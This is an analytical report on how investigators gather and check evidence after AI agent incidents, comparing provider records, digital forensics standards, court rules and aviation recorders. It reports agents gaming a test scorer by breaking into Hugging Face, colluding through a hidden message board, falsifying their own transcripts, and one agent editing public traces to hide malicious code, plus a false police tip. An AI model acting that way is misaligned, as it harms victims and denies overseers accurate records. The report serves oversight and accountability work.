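A person typing through an agent's account is the hardest for a website to detect, because the login, the delegated credential and perhaps the signature are all valid. Grigor and colleagues cite a case in which developers impersonated their own agent for financial gain. A system like VeriTrade can expose an action that has no matching model output. The investigator has to compare the proof with the action itself, because an operator could reuse an old proof or choose which outputs to reveal, as Grigor and colleagues acknowledge. A timestamp or an unpredictable random value would make old proofs easier to spot.

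Even a fresh, matching proof cannot rule out that a person told the model exactly what to write. The hotel manager could ask the model to reply with only the command to delete the guesthouse's entry. The model would produce the command and the provider could sign it, but the deletion would still be directed use.

### Origin and cause

If a trustworthy notary confirms that the provider's model requested the deletion, human impersonation becomes very unlikely. But the model would have made the same request if the manager had ordered it, if planted text had misled it, or if it had made a mistake, so the proof barely changes the relative odds of these three explanations.

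Proof that a model produced an output is evidence about the cause only when it also covers what the model received, such as a manager's order or planted text. In the case of Gemini's threat, the link and Google's statement are good evidence that Gemini wrote it, but finding out why would require the full text the model received, including anything the shared page left out.

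## Checking evidence held by the company under investigation

Proving that a model produced an output usually requires the provider's help, and finding out why requires more. When the provider also ran the agent, the company that may be at fault holds most of the evidence. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises checking its records.

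### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

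The agents were actually taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Both possibilities had wrongly included directed use, meaning that someone had aimed the agents at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the test or the model from its log, which contained what the agents did to its machines but not what anyone had told them to do.

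### Matching two companies' records

OpenAI describes in its technical report how it found the connection. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. The agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

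Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

The credentials are the weakest of these matches because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI inferred from this match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. An unrelated intruder is much less likely to have used the same storage account and also left behind the name of an OpenAI server.

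Outsiders know about this exchange mainly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent the matches because it was admitting responsibility for an attack. In a dispute, an investigator should ask each side for a hash of its records before either sees the other's. Otherwise, a company could read the victim's log and prepare records to fit it.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then gave access to researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of this access in unusual detail.

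| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' written reasoning |
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Main model | No access |
| OpenAI's systems | No direct access, but the researchers could request data |
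| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |

The transcripts, each the activity log of one agent's run, showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied them with software. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

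Wijk and colleagues also established that the agents were told to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and that any other approach would fail. The instructions did not include an attack on Hugging Face, so the attack was a model error and not directed use. Outsiders have not seen the instructions in the DseWiki case.

The transcripts also matched the victim's evidence on timing. In them, the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

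In the introduction to its report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Wijk and colleagues say more specifically that the agents aimed more to trick the scorer than to get the answers. OpenAI discusses cheating later in its report, and the two accounts agree on most points. But OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when writing its report, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

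The lack of access to the main model was a serious limitation because it ruled out replay, so nobody could test whether a particular message had led an agent to join the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company.

A case at Anthropic suggests that replaying a model's runs can help test an explanation of its behavior. In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said the models seemed to have believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic published results from replaying parts of the runs. Making it clearer to one model, Claude Mythos 5, that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully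 change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

### Who chose the dates and the questions

OpenAI said the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software server that day. Wijk and colleagues could not check whether that was the first time. The agreed scope excluded the messages agents had been leaving each other since May and their later break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems, which continued up to 19 July.

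The researchers also agreed to answer only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether there had been similar incidents. OpenAI's report fills some of these gaps. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, though stopping it might have prevented the attack. This happened within the agreed dates but fell outside the seven questions, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the decision. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

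OpenAI requested one of the seven questions: whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test probably did contribute, since its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The question is fair, but the answer also shifts some responsibility away from OpenAI.

Even a small investigation can reach the wrong conclusion if its records start too late. If the hotel manager ordered the guesthouse's wiki entry deleted on Monday evening and the agent deleted it on Tuesday morning, a complete and genuine log of Tuesday could make the deletion look like the agent's own mistake. The investigator should choose where the records start, and move that point back if the earliest records refer to something before it.

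### Looking for gaps

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents whose part was less obvious. The researchers pointed out that the collection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This set consisted of every transcript that mentioned the main message board from ExploitGym runs by the two models involved from 7 to 13 July. Transcripts selected by a simple rule are better evidence than those a company judges relevant, because someone else can repeat the search.

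They then tested how much was missing:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, leaving out files.
2. For each one, they looked in the transcripts for the action that had written it.
3. They used the share they could trace to estimate how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered.

They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small pieces missing, so the collection contained a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure. If they had traced 91 of the 100 messages, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%.

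The test works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It cannot detect an agent that appears in neither, such as one that communicated only by another route. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the server. Wijk and colleagues thought this was plausible but did not check it carefully. They also found that agents had shared some files elsewhere.

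OpenAI's copy of the board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had enough control of the server that they could probably have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this before 13 July but never succeed. They consider it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy, though they could not rule it out.

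Anthropic found a much larger gap in its own search. Before its July announcement, it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as severe.

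The larger scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like.

### Transcripts with false entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts from OpenAI, about 7%, the agents had falsified records of their own actions. Their written reasoning suggests that they hoped to deceive the automated scorer, not a human investigator, but a false entry misleads an investigator too.

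All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They searched for subtler or more extensive ones but found none, and they found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify a transcript without leaving any sign, there should also have been some half-successful attempts. This is reasonable, because the agents improved their techniques gradually and discussed them on the message board. Still, the figure of 96 is a minimum, because the AI search that produced it missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the board.

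Tamper-evident logging would have preserved the false entries too, so an investigator needs a record from a system the agent could not reach. The obvious candidate is Hugging Face's log. The investigator could pick events from it at random and look for the matching actions in OpenAI's transcripts. An event with no match would suggest that a transcript is missing or falsified. However, the agents had taken control of some of Hugging Face's machines and might have interfered with the logs there.

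Reading a small random sample of transcripts does little to rule out infrequent falsification. Suppose an investigator reads 30 in full and finds no subtle falsification. If 10% of all the transcripts contained one, there would still be about a 4% chance of drawing 30 clean ones (0.9 to the 30th power), so the sample does little to rule out rates below 10%. Ruling out rates down to about 1% would require reading about 300 transcripts and recognising every falsification in them. Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens of ordinary English.

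### Using the suspect's model to read the evidence

Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The AI analysts made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first analyst might have exaggerated how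 worrying the episode was.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, but their analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had to take much of it on trust. They are less confident in their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident.

Hugging Face used a more independent tool, partly by accident. Safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests to process the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues met similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them.

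An investigator who has to use the company's model can measure how much it misses by planting known falsifications in copies of the transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it found 40 out of 50, its success rate would be 80%, and detecting 96 real falsifications would suggest there were about 120 in total. This assumes the real falsifications are no harder to find than the planted ones. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would also help.

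### An agent that edited its public traces

Agents can also change the evidence that outsiders see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents being tested for hacking ability had targeted real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

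In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Anyone who looked at the page afterwards would have seen the edited version. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind, which protected other users but took away more of the public evidence. An outsider would now need GitHub's internal records or an archived copy of the page. AISI had the agent's log, but AISI was also the operator and had enabled internet access and disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.

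AISI's account still has some strengths. The first alert came from monitoring network traffic, a record separate from the agents' transcripts. AISI reviewed all 122 runs by machine and by hand, which is feasible for that number. It also admitted, against its own interest, that some of the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI said it planned to have METR review the incident.

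The legal news service Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. That could mean that the events never happened or that someone told the agents to misbehave. It is hard to believe that the events were invented, because GitHub and the project's maintainer would have had to take part in the deception. If someone told the agents to misbehave, that would be directed use, and only the agents' full instructions could rule it out.

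### A false tip in two sets of records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip. In October 2026, it emerged that the police department and Anthropic each had a record of the tip.

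Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

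The Philadelphia police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the tip in their website's records, where it was marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

The police had a message and a date, but nothing to distinguish it from a human prankster's tip. Anthropic had the run that produced the message and the instructions behind it. The police record confirms that the tip arrived, so the public doesn't have to take Anthropic's word for that. The instructions show that this was a model error, because an employee told to try out web pages would not have thought the boss wanted a false murder tip, although careless wording contributed to the error.

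The comparison was possible only because the police still had the tip. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and informed the police nine days later. If the website had deleted its spam every month, Anthropic's record would have been the only one left. bdnews24's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), relaying the BBC, reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The same article lists the White House among the organisations affected, although Anthropic had said only that it briefed the White House.

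Earlier in September, Anthropic had announced that its scan of 481 million transcripts found no further cases "of similar or worse severity" to its four hacking incidents. The tip doesn't contradict this, since Anthropic considers it much less severe. But a reader could easily have taken the announcement to mean there was nothing else to find.

### Saying what was withheld

Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot look for the evidence those organisations hold. In the Philadelphia case, the police spoke publicly. The US State Department also said that an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to bdnews24. Where nobody else has come forward, outsiders have only Anthropic's description.

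A company may have to keep some evidence secret, but outside investigators can still insist on telling readers that evidence was withheld. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The exceptions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which could matter a great deal for explaining its behavior. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases.

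More extensive redactions leave readers dependent on the investigator's reputation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of Anthropic's research rather than an incident, but it raises the same problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot fully check the conclusions, but the table shows them roughly how much they are taking on trust.

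A right to block publication altogether is worse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic did not, and it redacted nothing. But if a company can veto every review, the public may see only the reviews the company finds acceptable, and the reviewers could truthfully say of each one that nobody had censored it.

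### Cooperative and compulsory access

Every outside investigator described so far was invited, which has advantages. Wijk and colleagues began work on 29 July, only 16 days after the attack ended, while OpenAI was still investigating. OpenAI's staff explained how they had assembled the data, supplied more when asked, and raised the researchers' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company that expected a lawsuit might have answered only the questions it had to.

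Inviting outsiders to check the evidence can also improve a company's own investigation. Anthropic, for example, found a fourth incident while preparing data for METR. The terms of outsiders' access may improve with practice. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents covers transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both parties agree.

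The best argument for compulsory access is a disclosure by Wijk and colleagues. They write in a footnote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting researchers in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but their disclosure shows that a company can influence a report even without redacting any of it.

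Companies also choose whether to invite researchers, and one with damaging records can decline. A victim like Hugging Face has no right to read another company's transcripts. OpenAI had publicly admitted its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack eight days before the researchers arrived, and Anthropic had disclosed three of its four incidents before it announced its agreement with METR. These cases show that cooperation can work when the company has already accepted responsibility, but they are little help in predicting what happens when a company denies that its system was involved or blames the operator.

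Forcing a company to hand over evidence also has drawbacks. A company that expects an investigator to seize its logs may record less, or route its internal discussions through lawyers. An order to hand over "all relevant records" still lets the company decide what is relevant, unless the investigator can search the systems directly and knows where to look. OpenAI's own staff had to explain how the transcripts fitted together, and an order cannot easily secure that kind of help.

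Access that companies grant voluntarily has probably revealed more about why agents misbehaved than court orders would have. But it is not enough to settle a dispute about the cause, because the company has the most to lose and can set the dates, choose the questions or refuse altogether. A power to compel access would be useful even if investigators rarely used it, because a company that could not refuse an investigation would have more reason to agree to fair terms. Proposals for a public investigation body include such a power.

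## What digital forensics standards require and how far they fit AI systems

Wijk and colleagues had to negotiate with OpenAI over which records they would see and for how long. Investigators who examine ordinary computers can follow written standards, most of which are designed for evidence on a device they can seize or copy. Many of their requirements also suit a hosted AI agent, which runs on a provider's servers, but some need restating and a few do not work for it.

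### What the standards ask for

The main standard for gathering digital evidence, ISO/IEC 27037 (ISO/IEC, 2012), divides the work into four steps. Identification means searching for possible evidence, recognising it and documenting it. Collection means gathering physical items, such as a laptop. Acquisition means copying data "within a defined set", and preservation means protecting the evidence from change. The devices covered include floppy disks and personal digital assistants, which shows the standard's age. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037* (2012) still lists the text as current, but under review.

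The standard requires investigators to handle evidence in a way that has four properties:

- Auditability: an independent assessor can find out what the investigators did and evaluate it.
- Repeatability: the same procedure, with the same tools and under the same conditions, gives the same result.
- Reproducibility: the same procedure still gives the same result with different tools and under different conditions.
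- Justifiability: the investigators can show that their actions and methods were the best choice in the circumstances.

Three companion standards from 2015 cover other parts of an investigation. ISO/IEC 27041 covers checking that a method is fit for its purpose. ISO/IEC 27042 covers analysis and calls for records detailed enough for others to scrutinise the investigators' work independently (ISO/IEC, 2015). ISO/IEC 27043 describes the whole process, including preparations made before an incident.

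SP 800-86, a 2006 NIST guide for organisations responding to attacks on their own systems, divides forensic work into four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. British police forces follow four principles, last revised by their chief officers' association in 2012. Police should not change data that a court may rely on. Anyone who has to access the original data must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects. Investigators must keep an audit trail that would let an independent person reach the same result. The officer in charge is responsible for compliance.

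The table applies these demands to a hosted agent.

| Demand | Does it fit a hosted agent? |
|---|---|
| Document every step | Yes, including steps the provider's staff take |
| Justify every choice | Yes |
| Record who held the evidence | Yes, but the record starts late |
| Collect short-lived evidence first | Yes, with a new list of what is short-lived |
| Leave the original unchanged | Only if investigators copy the agent's state before questioning it |
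| Get the same result again | Exactly for files, as a rate for the model's behaviour |
| Get the same result with other tools | Often not, because outsiders cannot run the model themselves |
| Copy the whole original | No, for the model and the provider's storage |

### A disk can be copied, but a provider's model usually cannot

An examiner who receives the hotel's computer can make an image, or bit-by-bit copy, of its disk. Matching hashes show that the image and the disk are identical. ISO/IEC note that an image includes deleted data. If the hotel manager had ordered the guesthouse's wiki entry removed and then deleted the order from the log, the examiner might still recover the order.

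The provider probably stores its records of the same agent alongside those of many other customers, so copying whole disks would expose those customers' records too. An employee would instead search for the hotel's records and export the results. The export contains only what the search found, and normally no deleted records. In ISO/IEC's terms, the provider has chosen the "defined set". The investigator should therefore ask for the exact search as well as its results, and preferably watch someone run it.

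The model is even harder to obtain, because its weights are among a provider's most valuable secrets and running them takes specialised hardware. The closest practical substitute for seizing the model is for the provider to keep that version unchanged, give the investigator a hash of its weights and settings, and allow supervised tests. The hash would show that the model tested in March was the one preserved in January. It could link that model to the deletion of the wiki entry only if the provider had also logged the hash when the entry was deleted.

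Investigators can easily and unknowingly break the British rule against changing data. If someone asks the hotel's agent why it deleted the entry, the scaffolding may save the conversation to the agent's memory and overwrite an older note. The agent might also log in to the wiki and try to repair the page. An investigator should first copy the memory, the settings and the conversation, then put any questions to a copy of the agent that has no access to real tools.

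### What disappears first

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells investigators to "proceed from the volatile to the less volatile". Its list starts with the contents of the processor and working memory, which are lost when the power goes off. Temporary files come next, followed by disks, logs stored on other machines and, eventually, archives.

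For a hosted agent, a reasonable order would be:

1. The text the agent is working with. In a long session, the scaffolding may replace earlier parts with a summary, leaving the original words only in a log, if anywhere.
2. The temporary container, a sealed-off workspace where the agent runs programs and saves files. The service may delete it when the session ends.
3. The web pages the agent read, which their owners can change at any time.
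4. The provider's log, which may last only a few weeks.
5. The model version, until the provider replaces or retires it.
6. The wiki's edit history, which may last for years.

The traditional order mostly reflects how hardware works, whereas much of the order for AI systems reflects what companies have decided to keep. An early request to suspend deletion could therefore save the provider's log, but not a container that no longer exists.

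Stopping a harmful agent can also destroy evidence. A hotel owner who closes the session may delete the container with it. If the service allows it, the owner should pause the agent and cut off its tools but leave the container in place. OpenAI copied the agents' message board late, which caused a related problem in the Hugging Face investigation.

### The same result, or the same rate

Two examiners who hash the same log should get the same string. This holds even if an unpredictable model generated much of the log, because the log is still an ordinary file.

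Replaying the agent is different, because the same inputs can produce different outputs. Suppose a team runs 200 replays with the suspect wiki page and gets 38 attempted deletions, then later gets 29 from another 200. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time, so the results are consistent. If the second set had produced only 12 deletions, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 times, and the team should look for something that had changed, such as a filter or the model version.

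Reproducibility is a stricter requirement, because another laboratory should be able to get a similar rate with its own equipment. It can try this with an open-weight model, but with a commercial model both laboratories would probably have to use the provider's servers, and a fault there could affect both in the same way. Similar results would then be evidence that neither laboratory had made a mistake, but not that the provider had supplied the right model.

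The standards also expect investigators to validate their methods. An AI tool that finds the faulty step in about half of a set of known failures may help investigators decide what to replay, but its answer alone should not settle a case. ISO/IEC 27042 allows new methods for unfamiliar evidence if investigators can show that the methods are fit for purpose, for example by testing them with planted falsifications.

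The justifiability requirement applies to AI systems unchanged. OpenAI could well justify deactivating the main model from the Hugging Face attack because leaving it running was dangerous, but the standard would require OpenAI to record that reason and consider whether a supervised copy could safely remain available.

### Who held the evidence

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. For the hotel agent's log, it might show that an engineer at the provider exported the file at 10:05 and computed its hash, that the guesthouse owner's lawyer received it at 11:30 and got the same hash, and that an expert later worked only on a copy. An unexplained gap or a changed hash would give the other side reason to question the log.

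The chain of custody normally starts when an investigator takes or receives the evidence. For a log held by the provider, the period before that may matter more, because the provider could have edited the log before exporting it. A laptop's owner can also alter files before the police arrive, but a surprise seizure leaves less time to do so, and the disk may retain traces of the change. An exported log has neither protection. If the log is tamper-evident and its root hash is stored elsewhere, the protected period can extend back to the time of the events.

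When investigators use AI to read the evidence, they should record each model's version, instructions and output. Otherwise nobody could check how a model reached its summary.

### How US courts treat machine records

Courts decide whether to admit a record before anyone weighs it. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. One way to do this for machine records, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. A log can be authentic, meaning it is the hotel's real log, and still be wrong.

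Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, and Rule 902(14) covers copied data, which the certifier usually authenticates by comparing hashes. If the guesthouse owner sued in a US federal court, the hotel's own contractor could certify that the logging software worked accurately and that the copy matched the file on the server. The owner would get notice and could challenge both claims. But neither certificate would rule out edits made before the file was copied or events missing from the log.

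Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) found that it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output in place of an expert's opinion. The party might use a Rule 902(13) certificate, or call a witness who merely "pressed the button". The committee therefore proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to the output itself.

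Some public commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters considered the original term "machine-generated" too broad. The committee's redraft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily calls for an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

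Even this version would not cover much of the evidence about an AI incident. It would probably cover an AI analyst's conclusion, drawn from thousands of transcripts, that nobody ordered an attack, but not the hotel agent's request to delete the wiki entry, because a party would offer that request as the act in dispute, not as expert opinion. An agent's later explanation of why it deleted the entry is harder to classify, because a person describing their own motives does not testify as an expert, and the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

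Rule 707 is not law. The committee declined to advance it in May 2026, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the courts need Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

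### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this default as "the computer is always right". A 1984 law had required proof that a computer was working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the presumption replaced this requirement on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

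The UK Post Office cases show how unreliable computer evidence can lead to wrongful convictions. The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster. More than 900 people were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). In 2019, the High Court found that the software contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing convictions en masse.

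A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall was in much the same position as the guesthouse owner. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records and the evidence of remote access, so the subpostmaster could not see the records needed to show that the computer was wrong. Some respondents to the government's 2025 consultation argued that the prosecution's failure to disclose evidence did more to cause the wrongful convictions than the faulty software. If that is right, abolishing the presumption without improving disclosure would solve only part of the problem.

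In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed replacing the presumption. Their amendment would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, objected that the prosecution relies on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases and might have to prove that every phone and social media platform had worked properly, even though British authorities cannot compel most foreign platforms to provide a statement.

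Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had anticipated this objection. He cited the minister's own letter about stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal courts there had not ground to a halt. Levitt said the comparisons needed more work. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without access to it. Levitt answered that once the defendant raised a real issue, the prosecution would have to prove that the computer was working accurately. That does not fully answer Kidron's question, because a defendant may need the records to raise the issue.

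The peers withdrew the amendment after Levitt promised new court rules providing for more disclosure where computer evidence could decide an issue. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record that it approved draft rules for consultation with those peers. The draft rules were meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which sounds narrower than Levitt's promise. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* places them in Part 20 of the procedure rules, on hearsay. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which mostly took effect on 5 October, did not change Part 20, and the presumption remains.

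The presumption that a computer "operated correctly" fits AI agents poorly. It makes some sense for the wiki's server, which either recorded the right time and account or did not. But a language model can run exactly as its developer designed it and still delete the wrong entry, so the presumption does not help to rule out model error. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny, one each for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. A court using such a scheme could examine the agent's output closely without demanding the same proof for every routine timestamp.

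### What crash investigators settle in advance

Forensic standards mostly cover how investigators should handle the evidence they find. Aviation rules also specify what an aircraft must record. US rules require newer airliners to record at least 88 kinds of flight data, including speed, altitude and control positions, and to keep the last 25 hours. A separate recorder captures sound in the cockpit.

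Annex 13 to the international aviation convention, maintained by the UN agency ICAO, sets out who investigates an accident. The country where it happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives with technical advisers from the companies. The manufacturer can therefore help explain the data without running the investigation. The lead investigator gets unrestricted access to the wreckage and recorders, whereas OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for Wijk and colleagues. Annex 13 also states that investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and it restricts other uses of cockpit recordings. This protection encourages candour, but someone seeking compensation may need to gather evidence separately.

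A US regulation lists what a car's event data recorder must store if the manufacturer fits one, including speed, braking and seat belt use. For years, it required five seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings per second. In 2024, the regulator adopted a requirement of 20 seconds, with ten readings per second. Manufacturers must make a tool for reading the data commercially available. Under a 2015 law, the car's owner or lessee owns the data, and others generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception to read it. Someone harmed by an AI agent has no comparable tool, and the provider controls much of the data.

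A car's recorder saves its data when a crash causes a sudden change in speed. An agent that deletes the wrong wiki entry produces no such signal, and people may not discover the harm for weeks, so an agent's recorder would have to save everything for a long time. It would also have to keep the text the agent read, which may include private messages or business secrets. That text is much harder to store and share than a car recorder's list of 88 measurements.

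Even a carefully specified recorder can lose evidence by overwriting it too soon. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody cut the power before it recorded over the emergency. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour voice recorders on new airliners.

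## What incident reporting laws require to be recorded and preserved

Aviation rules specify both what an aircraft must record and who may examine the recording. No AI law in force in early December 2026 specifies both for an agent like the hotel's. Most of the new laws specify when companies must notify an authority, usually after a death or comparably serious harm, but let the companies decide what evidence to keep. The European Union has the most detailed logging requirements, but it has postponed them until at least December 2027.

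### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, and systems used in listed fields, such as recruitment, education and policing.

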